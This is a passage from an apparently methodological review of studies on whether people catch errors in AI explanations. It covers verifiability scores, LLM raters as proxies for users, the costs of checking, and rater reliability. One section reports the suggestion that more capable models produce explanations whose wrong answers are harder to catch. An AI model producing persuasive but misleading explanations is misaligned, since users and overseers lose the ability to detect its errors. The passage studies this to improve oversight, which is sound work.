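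The paper also contains an error in its F0.5 scores, which it recommends for settings where accepting a wrong answer is the worse mistake. F0.5 combines precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) with the hit rate, and gives precision more weight. The paper reports 0.589 for the trace and 0.606 for the dual explanation, but its own precision and hit rate give 0.608 for the trace, so the two are practically tied on this measure as well.

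With 25 people per condition, the experiment was too small to establish a difference between the trace and the dual explanation. Each d′ in the table has a margin of error of roughly ±0.37, even if we generously assume that a person's eight judgements are independent. The trace and the dual explanation differ by 0.04, with a margin of about ±0.5. Their differences from the answer-only condition, 0.38 and 0.35, are also within that margin. An experiment of this design would need roughly 100 people per condition to detect differences of that size reliably.

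The analysis in the paper's statistical appendix gives a similar result for the main comparison. Palod and colleagues fitted a regression that allows for differences between people and between problems, and compared every condition with the dual explanation. Accuracy with the trace was not significantly different from accuracy with the dual explanation (p = 0.933). The odds of a correct judgement were 28% lower with the answer only (p = 0.032), which is their best evidence that the dual explanation helped. But a simpler comparison in the same appendix puts that advantage at 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero. The regression's p-value of 0.032 is probably too low, because its margin of error is about a quarter smaller than the raw number of judgements would give, and allowing for differences between people usually makes the margin larger. The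 researchers did not test the trace against the answer only, so they cannot say that the dual explanation was the only one to improve on it.

The trace and the dual explanation do seem to differ in response bias. People who read a trace accepted about 66% of all answers, against 57% for those who read a dual explanation or only the answer. Even this difference is a little too small to be sure of. If it is real, the better choice depends on the setting. Per 100 answers, half of them wrong, readers of the dual explanation would accept about four fewer wrong answers and reject about four more right ones. A hospital more worried about wrong diagnoses than delays should prefer the dual explanation. But if the model were right 90% of the time and people still accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, readers of the trace would judge 73% of answers correctly and readers of the dual explanation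 66%, while someone who accepted every answer would be correct on 90%.

Participants' answers about helpfulness give the best evidence for the worry that traces persuade people. When participants said a trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said it had not helped, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Participants may have called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer, so this does not show that finding it helpful made their judgements worse. With the dual explanation, people judged more answers correctly when they found it helpful (64%) than when they did not (51%).

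Results also varied with whether participants thought they could solve the problem themselves. Among those who thought they might solve it given time, accuracy was highest with the dual explanation (64.0%), followed by the trace (61.7%) and the answer only (47.4%). Among those who said they could not solve it, accuracy was slightly higher with the trace (58.9%) than with the dual explanation (56.7%). These subgroups are smaller still, so both gaps between the two explanations are weak evidence that either one works better.

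Larger collections of data do not show a clear benefit from explanations either. Berger and colleagues reanalysed about 50,000 decisions by 1,423 people in 16 conditions that paired AI advice with some form of explanation, such as highlighted words or similar examples. They found no consistent rise in d′ compared with advice alone. But the conditions were mixed, and included one that used a random heat map and another that only told people how accurate the model was.

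Berger and colleagues also found that people were markedly reluctant to accept AI advice, the opposite of the leaning in the exam study. When people's first judgement differed from the AI's advice, they switched to it 34% of the time when it was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6. Anyone comparing scores between the two studies has to check which decisions they include, because Berger and colleagues, unlike the exam study, left out every case in which the person had agreed with the AI from the start.

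### Balanced verifiability

An answer-only group shows how much an explanation adds on average. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for each answer. Raters, who may be people or language models, judge the answer first without its explanation and then with it. The first verdict sorts the answers into four cells.

| Cell | Model's answer | Verdict without the explanation | Correct verdict with the explanation |
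|---|---|---|---|
| False positive (FP) | Wrong | Accepted | Now rejected |
| True negative (TN) | Wrong | Rejected | Still rejected |
| False negative (FN) | Right | Rejected | Now accepted |
| True positive (TP) | Right | Accepted | Still accepted |

In each cell, v is the share of answers that the rater judges correctly once the explanation is available. Balanced verifiability is the plain average of the four:

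v_bal = ¼ × (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

A rater who accepts everything scores 0, 0, 1 and 1, which averages 0.5. A rater who ignores the explanations and repeats their first verdict scores 0, 1, 0 and 1, which also averages 0.5. To score higher, a rater has to change more wrong verdicts to right ones than right verdicts to wrong ones, with each cell counting equally.

Zhu and colleagues applied the measure to seven models, using 200 questions sampled from each of five sets, two in mathematics and three in factual knowledge. Three small language models (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) served as raters. On GSM8K, which contains primary-school word problems, DeepSeek-V3 answered 95.9% of questions correctly. When the raters had accepted one of its wrong answers without an explanation, they rejected it after reading the explanation only 7.3% of the time. The rates in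 the other three cells were 26.3%, 95.0% and 99.1%, so its balanced verifiability was 0.57. Tulu 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, answered 88.2% correctly but scored 0.79 for balanced verifiability, mostly because the raters caught far more of its errors.

In all five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to be among the least verifiable, and most of the difference was in the two cells with wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training makes models more persuasive as it makes them more capable. The clearest exception was on the harder mathematics set, MATH500, where Llama 4 Maverick answered 90.3% of questions correctly and had the highest balanced verifiability of any model, 0.83.

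These raters do show the pattern, but at least two things besides persuasiveness could explain it. A strong model gets the easy questions right, so its errors come from questions that are hard for anyone to check. The raters were also weaker than some of the models they were judging. The first verdict corrects for difficulty only roughly, because it sorts answers into just two levels.

The scores for the strongest models are also unsteady. A model that is right 98% of the time gets about four of 200 questions wrong, and those few errors are the only answers in two cells that make up half the score. If a cell held three answers, changing one verdict would move the total by 0.08.

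Zhu and colleagues also followed Tulu 3.1 8B and another small model, OLMo 2 7B, through post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. They conclude that post-training raised accuracy but did not consistently raise verifiability. Their full results are more favourable, since the finished model scored between 0.05 and 0.13 higher than the raw one in all eight comparisons (two models on four sets of questions). The gain came mostly from right answers, which raters accepted more readily. Results on wrong answers were mixed. For Tulu on GSM8K, the share of initially accepted errors that raters caught fell from 72% to 60% after preference optimisation, a stage in which the model learns from comparisons between better and worse responses. Someone worried about missed errors should therefore look at the two wrong-answer cells separately, because the average can rise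 while they fall.

### Two rewriting methods that helped

Zhu and colleagues then tried to make explanations more verifiable by having a model rewrite them without changing the answer. Changing only the style did not reliably help. Numbered steps, a more formal tone and simpler wording each lowered balanced verifiability on GSM8K for all three models tested, by up to 0.08. Rewriting only the least confident responses to sound uncertain did little better than rewriting every response that way, because the models' confidence often did not indicate which answers were wrong.

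Two methods did help, and both added information that the original explanation lacked. For mathematics, "reflect-and-rephrase" uses a model to compare a response with several others to the same question and rewrite it, marking the steps where they disagree as doubtful. This raised balanced verifiability by 0.02 to 0.08 in all six combinations of model and question set.

Reflect-and-rephrase did not work consistently on factual questions, where a false claim about history, for example, does not contradict the next line as a wrong sum would. For these questions, the researchers used "oracle-rephrase". The rewriting model splits the explanation into separate claims, a stronger model checks each one, and the rewritten text has a visible note beside any claim the checker found wrong or could not verify. The gains were between 0.03 and 0.09.

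In the loan example, oracle-rephrase would put a note beside the misread income. That would probably help the bank employee, but another model would have done part of her scrutiny. If the checker is good enough to find the error, the bank could also have it correct the decision. Language models judged all the rewritten explanations, so we don't yet know whether people catch more errors with either method.

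### Nineteen students and three models

Most of these results therefore rest on the assumption that the raters respond to explanations roughly as people would. Zhu and colleagues tested this with 19 university students and 40 responses from MATH500, ten from each of the four cells. Each student judged eight responses without an explanation and eight different ones with one, in alternating order. They had no calculator or scratch paper.

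The students' judgements were correct 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% of the time with them. With only about 145 judgements in each condition, the small drop could easily be chance, but the results show no sign that explanations helped. These students were unusually capable. To take part, they had to pass a test of judging explained answers and locating the errors, which is very close to the skill the study measured. Weaker students might have gained more from explanations, or been more easily misled by them.

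Whether the models matched the students depended on how the researchers asked. When the models had to answer yes or no immediately, they were right 55.0% of the time without an explanation and 84.8% with one. When they could first reason in a scratchpad, they were right 85.0% of the time without an explanation and 90.8% with one. The apparent effect of explanations therefore depends on the method, and was much smaller when the models had a scratchpad.

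| How the raters judged | Without explanation | With explanation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, no scratchpad | 55.0% | 84.8% | +29.8 |
| Models, scratchpad | 85.0% | 90.8% | +5.8 |
| Models, scratchpad only without explanation | 85.0% | 84.8% | −0.2 |
| Students | 83.6% | 80.9% | −2.7 |

A researcher using the first method would have reported that explanations help greatly. Zhu and colleagues used the third method for their main results because it came closest to the students. That was reasonable, but they reported agreement on the same 40 responses they had used to choose the method, and it may fit other tasks less well.

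The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Under the chosen method, kappa between models and students was 0.48 without explanations and 0.50 with them. The researchers call this high agreement, but most of it follows from both groups usually being right. With explanations, if a model judges 84.8% of answers correctly, a student judges 80.9% correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, they will give the same verdict on 71.5% of answers. Half the answers were correct, so chance agreement is about 50%, and kappa comes to about 0.43. The same calculation without explanations gives 0.47, almost exactly the observed 0.48.

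The study shows that the models were about as accurate as these students, but it gives little evidence that they made the same mistakes. A stand-in for users has to make the same mistakes, because the experimenter wants to know which wrong answers will fool people. The low figures are partly due to students disagreeing with one another, which limits how closely any model could match them. Newer models would probably catch more errors than these three, which would make them worse stand-ins for users.

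### Other attempts to replace participants

Language models are attractive substitutes for users because they can answer thousands of questions for little money and without fatigue. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated one user study of explanations with seven models and reproduced most of its conclusions, though agreement varied between models.

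Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested the idea more widely. They ran adapted versions of five published studies with 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, as participants, and compared the resulting rankings of explanations with those from the human studies. The average agreement was 0.65, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

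The study closest to testing scrutiny examined whether explanations helped people combine their own judgement with an AI's advice. The 14 models averaged 0.67, and all scored above zero. But the study compared only three conditions, which can be ranked in six orders, so a random ranking would score above zero half the time. Kenny and colleagues set aside a second version of the task, in which participants classified short texts, because the models did so well without help that explanations had little room to improve their results.

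Kenny and colleagues also work out when a model's ranking can be trusted. A model may misjudge how well people do with each explanation, but it still ranks two explanations correctly if its errors are equal, or if they differ by less than people's actual results do. Language models are therefore most dependable for explanations with very different effects. In the exam study, accuracy was 60.4% with both the trace and the dual explanation, so a model that ranked one above the other would not have reflected any difference in people's accuracy.

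Language models can get the direction of an effect right but its size wrong. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) used models to repeat an experiment in which people rated the accuracy of political headlines with or without an AI's assessment of the headlines' credibility. Some models reproduced the human pattern, while others exaggerated or distorted the effects. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria as they worked through tasks with an AI agent, and concluded that the simulated users were unreliable proxies.

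Telling a model to act like a particular kind of person does not reliably make it answer like one. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) cites Liu and colleagues, who found that different models answered quite differently when given the same description of a person. Only one of the models reproduced the expected result that the wording of a question sways economists less than laypeople. The paper also cites Aher and colleagues, who found that models playing human participants can be more accurate than people. That is a serious flaw in a study of the errors people miss, and prompting a model to behave like a tired credit officer may not fix it.

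### When a language-model rater is good enough

Language-model raters are useful for preparing an experiment. Before recruiting 600 people for the loan study, the researchers could give several models all 60 files. If every model reaches the right decision from the file alone, the errors may be too obvious. If no model can find a planted error even when told to look for one, the researchers should check that the file contains the evidence needed to find it. *UnexpectedParrots* describes using models in this way to pilot a study before people take part. A wrong prediction at this stage does little harm, because the human results will correct it.

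Language models can also narrow down a long list of candidate explanations. A team with 20 ways of presenting a loan explanation cannot test them all on credit officers, but it can have models from several companies judge them and drop those that do clearly worse with every model. Kenny and colleagues recommend the method as a complement to user testing, not as a replacement. People still need to judge small differences between the remaining candidates.

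Language models are a poor substitute for users when the result is supposed to describe people. Testing a model cannot show how many errors bank employees miss, how long they take to check, or whether they open the payslips without being told to. A model processes every line it receives, and skipping lines is one of the main ways people miss errors. Models also cannot be used to determine whether an explanation made people more trusting, because a model's tendency to answer "yes" depends heavily on the prompt. Researchers also give language models simulation tasks, but the rater does not need to resemble a person in those tasks because they test whether explanations are faithful.

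Using language models to judge thousands of explanations, too many for people to judge, is defensible if people also judge a random sample of the same explanations. The sample should come from the same task, and the people should be the kind of users the result is about. The researcher should then compare the models' verdicts with the people's, looking at wrong answers separately, and check that the two agree more often than their accuracy alone would predict. Zhu and colleagues have begun such a check for mathematics, with 19 students and 40 answers, but they have no human data for the factual questions that make up three of their five sets.

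## What it costs a user to check an explanation

Checking an explanation takes time, and a bank employee with 40 loan files to clear has to decide which ones to check. Researchers who study scrutiny therefore have to measure how long it takes as well as whether it succeeds. Most of their evidence on time is about how long people take to find out whether an answer and its supporting statements are true. Reading more would not tell the employee whether an explanation is faithful to how the AI reached its answer.

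### Tracing a route through a maze

Fok and Daniel Weld argue that an explanation helps only if using it to check the answer is easier than solving the problem. They say this is why explanations so rarely lead to complementary performance, in which a person and an AI system together decide better than either does alone.

The main example is a maze. The question is whether any route leads from the entrance to the exit, and the AI answers yes. A user who sees only the answer can trust it, ignore it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its route, she can check whether it crosses a wall, and she has to solve the maze herself only when it does. This way, she can beat the AI even if it is less accurate than she is, because she keeps its good answers and replaces the bad ones.

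Fok and Weld compare the drawn route to a certificate, computer scientists' term for information that makes a solution quick to check. One hard problem they mention is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Nobody knows a method that finds such a colouring quickly for every large network, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each connection once. The comparison is loose because computers solve mazes easily, but a person takes a long time to solve a large maze and can follow a drawn route quickly.

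A certificate can confirm an AI's answer but can't refute it. If the AI says that a maze can be solved but draws a route that crosses a wall, another route may still work, so the person has to solve the maze to check the answer. If the AI says that the maze can't be solved, it has no route to draw. Similarly, an employee who finds that an explanation for a loan refusal misstates the applicant's income has to assess the application from scratch, because the applicant's debts may still justify the refusal.

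Whether an explanation lets a user verify an answer also depends on the task. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia article can be enough. Users can't confirm that a film review is favourable from highlighted praise alone, because the reviewer may turn against the film in the last line. For some predictions, no explanation allows verification. Fok and Weld describe two borrowers with identical applications, one of whom repays while the other defaults, so nothing in the applications could verify a prediction about either. Because Fok and Weld judge explanations by whether they allow verification, they also think faithfulness matters little for a single decision.

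### Twenty-nine earlier results

To support the theory, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. For each, they record whether the explanation enabled verification and whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

| Explanation enables verification? | Team beat both? | Results |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but the AI's answer and confidence score alone also achieved this | 3 |
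| Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Yes | No | 0 |

No result in Fok and Weld's list contradicts the theory. But they don't say who decided which explanations enable verification, by what rule, or whether that person already knew each study's results. Someone who knew the results could easily have labelled the successful explanations as verifiable without meaning to.

Two of the studies, one by Parrish and colleagues and one by Bowman and colleagues, used written rationales to help people answer multiple-choice questions about long texts. Fok and Weld label the first as not enabling verification and the second, in which the explanations were interactive, as enabling it. Being able to question the AI may well make its answers easier to verify, but without a rule fixed in advance, readers cannot tell whether the label was based on the explanation or on the study's result. A yes-or-no label also fits poorly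 with Fok and Weld's view that verifiability is a matter of degree.

Researchers could test the theory more fairly by timing one group as they solve each problem alone and another as they use the explanation to check an answer. If the theory is right, explanations should help most on the problems where they save the most time.

### When a check is worth making

Even an easy check may not be worth making if errors are rare or harmless. For an employee who would otherwise accept the answer, checking is worthwhile when

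p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·K > c

The first term is the expected gain from catching an error, and the second is the expected loss from objecting to a right answer. The example values below are for a small loan, where a wrongful refusal costs the bank a little profit.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the answer is wrong | 0.1 |
| d | Chance that the check catches an error | 0.6 |
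| L | Loss averted by catching it, after the cost of putting it right | $50 |
| f | Chance that the check leads her to reject a right answer | 0.1 |
| K | Cost of rejecting a right answer | $5 |
| c | Cost of the check | $2.50 |

If the employee's time costs $30 an hour, a five-minute check costs $2.50. The expected gain from checking is 0.1 × 0.6 × $50 = $3.00, and the expected cost of false alarms is 0.9 × 0.1 × $5 = $0.45. The difference is $2.55, so the check is worth making, but only by five cents.

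If the bank installs a better model that is wrong only 5% of the time, the gain falls to $1.50 and the cost of false alarms rises slightly to $0.475, which leaves about $1.03. The check still costs $2.50, so the employee should skip it. With these values, checking stops being worthwhile once the error rate drops below about 9.8%.

Undetected errors rise from four to five in every 100 files. The old model made ten errors, and the employee's checks caught six. The better model makes five, but she no longer checks, so she misses them all. The bank still saves money because it no longer pays for the checks. Applicants are worse off, unless the bank counts the harm to them as part of L.

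A better explanation could make checking worthwhile again, but only if it saves time. At an error rate of 5%, catching every error would save an average of $2.03 per check, which is less than the $2.50 that a five-minute check costs. An explanation that cut the check to two minutes would lower that cost to $1.00, making the check worthwhile even if the employee still caught only 60% of errors.

The formula also complicates the idea of over-reliance. An experimenter counts every accepted wrong answer as over-reliance, even when an employee sensibly skipped the check. Fok and Weld call this grading by outcome. They would rather grade the strategy, counting reliance as appropriate whenever the AI can be expected to do better than the person. Their version compares only accuracy, but it is easy to extend to the time and effort of checking.

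The employee has to guess most of these numbers. A fluent explanation may lower her estimate of p without changing the real error rate. The effort of checking, c, is also her own, while the bank or the applicant bears most of L, so she may skip checks that the bank would want her to make.

### Five experiments with mazes

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with 731 online participants that varied the effort and benefits of checking the AI. Participants had to find the real exit from each maze among four possible ones. They saw a simulated AI's suggestions, which were normally right 80% of the time. In pilot tests, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time.

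The first experiment varied the difficulty of the maze. Some participants saw only the exit the AI had chosen, while others also saw its route highlighted. In hard mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. In easy mazes (10 by 10) and medium ones (25 by 25), the researchers found no clear difference. They reason that an easy maze takes so little effort to solve that seeing the route saves almost none.

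That reasoning fits the theory, but the experiment supports only half of it. The highlighted route clearly helped in hard mazes, but the estimates for easy and medium mazes are so uncertain that it may have helped just as much there.

In the second experiment, some participants got the route as written directions, such as "left, up, right". The directions contained the same information as a highlighted route, but people had to trace them through the maze step by step. They accepted more wrong answers than people with highlighted routes, in both medium and hard mazes. In a further analysis, the researchers found no difference between written directions and no explanation at all.

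In the third experiment, the software found the AI's errors for users and marked them clearly. When the AI's route crossed a wall, the rest of the line turned blue. None of the 15 people in this group accepted a wrong answer, but each saw only about three, so the true rate of accepting wrong answers could still be several per cent.

In the fourth experiment, all 114 participants solved hard mazes, some for a bonus of one cent per correct answer and others for 50 cents. Those offered 50 cents accepted fewer wrong answers. In the formula, a bonus for correct answers increases L from the employee's point of view. A bank that pays employees by the number of files they clear does the reverse, because they lose money for every minute they spend checking.

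In the last experiment, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with the AI's answer alone and earning fewer credits for solving one with an explanation. After each choice, the software adjusted the lower offer to find the point at which the two options were equally attractive. On medium mazes, participants gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted route than for written directions. Since 100 credits were worth ten cents, the easier format was worth almost two cents more per maze. Five choices per person give only a rough price, but researchers can use this method to measure effort in the same units as reward.

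These experiments did not test the certificate's main weakness, which is that a real system sometimes reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. The AI's route was always valid when its answer was right and always crossed a wall when its answer was wrong. Participants practised with feedback, so they could learn that a broken route meant a wrong exit. People who applied the same rule to a real system would reject right answers that came with bad reasoning.

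### Seconds spent on explanations

Longer explanations take more effort to check, though some kinds of length add more effort than others. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) measured this in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* They invented aliens with unfamiliar tastes and illnesses so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Each participant saw a situation, a set of if-then rules and a recommended meal or medicine, and judged whether the recommendation followed from the rules.

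Almost every added complication made people slower, but additional lines and newly defined concepts slowed them much more than repeated terms did. Participants also seemed to prefer one complicated line to several simple ones that each introduced a new concept. This suggests that a loan explanation that invents a category such as "discretionary risk" and then refers to it may take longer to check than one that uses a long sentence about holidays. But participants had an easier task than the bank employee, because they only checked whether a recommendation matched the rules, not whether the rules were true.

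People may spend very little time on an explanation when nobody makes them check it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare ways of presenting explanations and found that many participants had hardly looked at them. Each of the 283 participants predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion (with an explanation in most conditions), and then made a final choice. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

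In a later part of the study, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to pick the wrong option, and 87% did not follow it. Some may have read it but ignored it because it was so odd. The instruction also appeared in the easiest case, where everyone who saw it had already made the same choice as the AI.

That last detail probably explains much of the result. Across the whole study, participants took only about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them. Agreement makes an error seem less likely, so checking seems less worthwhile. The drawback is that people look least closely when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

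Spending more time on an explanation did not always improve people's scrutiny. Compared with seeing no explanation, people took 1.9 times as long with highlights, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with text, although all three presented the same information. Among people without experience of AI, those who read the text became more willing to change their minds, but they gave up their own first choice almost as often when the AI was wrong (73% of the time) as when it was right (77%).

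Overall, participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases, or 73%, so participants would have done about as well by accepting every suggestion without checking it. A participant who noticed this had little reason to study the explanations.

### Links and uncertainty scores

An employee can check a claim more reliably against a document than against the model's own account of it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether links to sources help. They gave 308 people hard yes-or-no questions, each with an answer from a fictional language model. Half the answers were wrong. The answers came with a paragraph of supporting details, three clickable sources, both or neither.

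| What participants saw | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong | Minutes when AI was right | Minutes when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 1.24 | 1.39 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 1.30 | 1.44 |

The explanation took little time to read and made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources took longer to read but helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. When an explanation was added to the sources, people lost most of the improvement in rejecting wrong answers, perhaps because those who had read a convincing paragraph felt less need to look further.

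Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, while 45 clicked on at least one in each of the four tasks that offered them. People spent about two minutes on a question when they clicked and about one when they did not. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they clicked and 24.2% if sources were available but they did not click. People who click may be more careful in other ways, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. The sources were real and mostly accurate, yet people who opened them still accepted almost two thirds of the wrong answers.

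Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so participants could notice a problem without clicking anything. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Comparing the two numbers takes only a glance, but participants still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions produced contradictions, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

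Another way to save effort is to show people where errors are likely. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people difficult medical questions with answers from a language model. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, while the others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, for each reasoning step or for each word.

People who saw scores for reasoning steps did less checking outside the answer. They clicked links on an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% for the group without scores, and searched the web on an estimated 25%, compared with 34%. The sizes of these differences are doubtful, because elsewhere the paper says people who saw step scores clicked links 12% of the time when the answer was right and 20% when it was wrong, which cannot average 32%. Scores for individual words instead made people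 agree with the model more often.

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy or the time people took. The same model produced the answers and the scores, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that such scores are often overconfident. In the formula, an uncertainty display changes the user's estimate of p. It saves effort only if the errors are where the scores are high. Otherwise it may draw people away from sources that could have corrected the answer.

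### Scrutiny in real conversations

Participants in these experiments knew they were being studied. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined conversations with assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to find out what people do in ordinary use. The conversations came from two collections, one of publicly shared conversations and one from users who had agreed to be recorded. In 368,644 exchanges, the assistant made a claim or recommendation that the user could check, and the user replied to it.

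In 28.7% of these exchanges, the user either asked for support (such as "Are you sure?") or disputed the answer (such as by offering a correction). Biswas and Lin call these checking and challenging. These replies were concentrated in certain conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users checked or challenged the answer about 71% of the time or more. Heavy scrutiny was more common in requests for technical help than in requests for writing help.

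The 28.7% figure measures only visible scrutiny. Biswas and Lin did not determine whether the answers were right or whether the questions exposed any errors. They also could not see whether users clicked a source or looked something up elsewhere, so a user who silently checked a claim and carried on counts as accepting it. A language model classified the replies. One person reviewed a sample and agreed with about nine in ten of the model's "checking" or "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many such replies the model missed.

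Users often had little to check against. Only 1.33% of the answers in these exchanges contained an explicit link, while 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority. The 31.9% is probably too high, because only about two thirds of the detected phrases in a small sample were genuine appeals to authority. The 1.33% may be too low, because the collections did not preserve everything on the user's screen. For example, links appear in 0.5% of the recorded answers from Perplexity, a search engine that normally shows its sources.

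When the assistant gives no link, the easiest way for a user to check a claim is to ask the assistant to confirm it. This takes a few seconds, but the reply comes from the system that made the claim. The value of this check depends on how often it catches an error, which these conversations don't show.

### Errors caught per hour

Experimenters usually report accuracy and time separately, which makes it hard to see what people gained for their effort. Dividing the number of errors caught by the total time spent combines them into one measure. An experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) shows how this measure works and what it can hide.

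Researchers asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation by a language model. The researchers prompted the model to justify the answer, but it sometimes argued against a wrong one instead. Readers can estimate how many errors each group caught from the reported accuracy and acceptance rates and the 30% error rate.

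| Supporting material | Seconds per answer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Errors caught per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 74% | 9% | 17 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 81% | 16% | 26 |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 41% | 2% | 17 |

People with the model's explanation caught as many errors per hour as people with the full article, because they checked answers faster and so met more errors. But they missed well over half of the errors, while people with the article missed about a quarter. That difference might not matter to a team with endless files and no serious risks, but it would matter a great deal to a bank that has to get every decision right. A study should therefore report the share of errors caught as well as the number caught per hour.

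It should also report how many right answers people rejected, because someone who rejected every answer at a glance would have the highest hourly rate. People who saw the three paragraphs had the highest rate in this experiment, but they also rejected the most right answers, perhaps because the paragraphs did not always contain enough to confirm a longer answer.

The hourly rates depend on how many answers are wrong. If 10% had been wrong instead of 30%, and people had worked in the same way, each rate would have fallen to a third. The share of wrong answers also affects how much time a new feature adds for each extra error caught. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw sources with the answer caught ten more of every 100 wrong answers than people who saw the answer alone. They spent half a minute longer on each wrong answer and 0.19 minutes longer on each right one. With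 equal numbers of both, each additional error caught took about seven extra minutes. If only one answer in ten had been wrong, it would have taken about 22, because people would have spent most of the added time on right answers. This calculation leaves out that sources also reduced the number of right answers rejected.

Time measurements should include every judgement. Irons and colleagues timed only the correct ones, so the hourly rates in the table are based on the assumption that incorrect judgements took equally long. Mean times can also be misleading. In Spillner and colleagues' study of university students, the mean time for a final decision was 13.2 seconds but the median was 5.9, because a few people took several minutes.

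In the loan experiment, the researchers can record the time from opening each file to submitting a decision. For each group, they should report the median and total time, the share of wrong decisions caught, the share of right decisions rejected and the number of errors caught per hour. Since half the model's decisions in the experiment are wrong, they should then recalculate errors caught per hour for the error rate the bank expects. The limit of three minutes per file caps the checking time they can observe. A small pilot without the limit would show how long employees need for a full check and whether the explanation shortens it.

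## Why users' judgements of explanations are unreliable

Asking employees which explanations they find clear, helpful or trustworthy would be cheaper for the bank than testing whether they catch errors. Researchers often collect such ratings, which take a few seconds each and don't require a list of known errors. But the ratings can be inconsistent. Two employees may score the same explanation differently, or one employee may give it a 5 on Monday and a 3 on Thursday. Ratings can also be consistently wrong, as when everyone gives a high score to a fluent explanation of a mistaken refusal.

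People's judgements of answers have the same two faults. In most of the experiments below, people judge whether an answer is factually correct. A few test whether people can predict what a system will do, which is closer to testing faithfulness.

### How many raters are enough

The reliability of a set of ratings is the share of their variation that comes from real differences between the explanations. The rest is noise, which depends on who gave the rating and when. Suppose one rater has a reliability of 0.3, so 30% of the variation reflects the explanations and 70% is noise. If several people rate every explanation and the researchers average their scores, the differences between explanations remain while the noise partly cancels out. With k raters, the variance due to noise falls to 1/k of its original size, and the reliability of the average is

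R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one rater. This is the Spearman–Brown formula. With ten raters and r = 0.3, it gives 3 / 3.7, or 0.81. Nine raters would give 0.79, so a researcher who wants a reliability of 0.8 needs ten.

| Reliability of one rater | Raters needed for 0.8 | Raters needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 | 81 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 4 |

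In the loan experiment, each group has 150 people. They all review the same four files, and each person also reviews eight of the other 56, so each of those 56 files gets about 21 judgements per group. The average of 21 judgements has a reliability of 0.9 even if a single person's judgement has a reliability of only 0.3.

The formula assumes that raters make unrelated mistakes. Suppose a clumsy but sound explanation deserves a 5, and a fluent one that misstates the applicant's income deserves a 4. If every employee adds two points for fluency, the average scores will settle at 5 and 6. Adding more raters makes the bank more certain of the wrong ranking. Reliability doesn't reveal the problem, because every rater adds the same two points and the formula counts them as a real difference between the explanations.

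Researchers can help find out why people's scores disagree by showing them some explanations twice, far enough apart that they don't remember their first score. If an employee often gives the same explanation two different scores, her ratings are noisy and averaging will help. If her scores are consistent but differ from her colleagues', they may be reading the explanation differently. If a credit officer gives it a 2 and a novice gives it a 6, the average of 4 doesn't reflect either person's judgement.

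### Fourteen statements about a film

*Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality* (Balog and Radlinski, 2020) tested how consistently people rate the seven aims that Tintarev and Masthoff defined for recommender systems. People first described the films they liked and disliked. Crowd workers then chose a film for each person and wrote a short explanation meant to serve one aim, such as persuading the reader or revealing the writer's assumptions so the reader could correct them.

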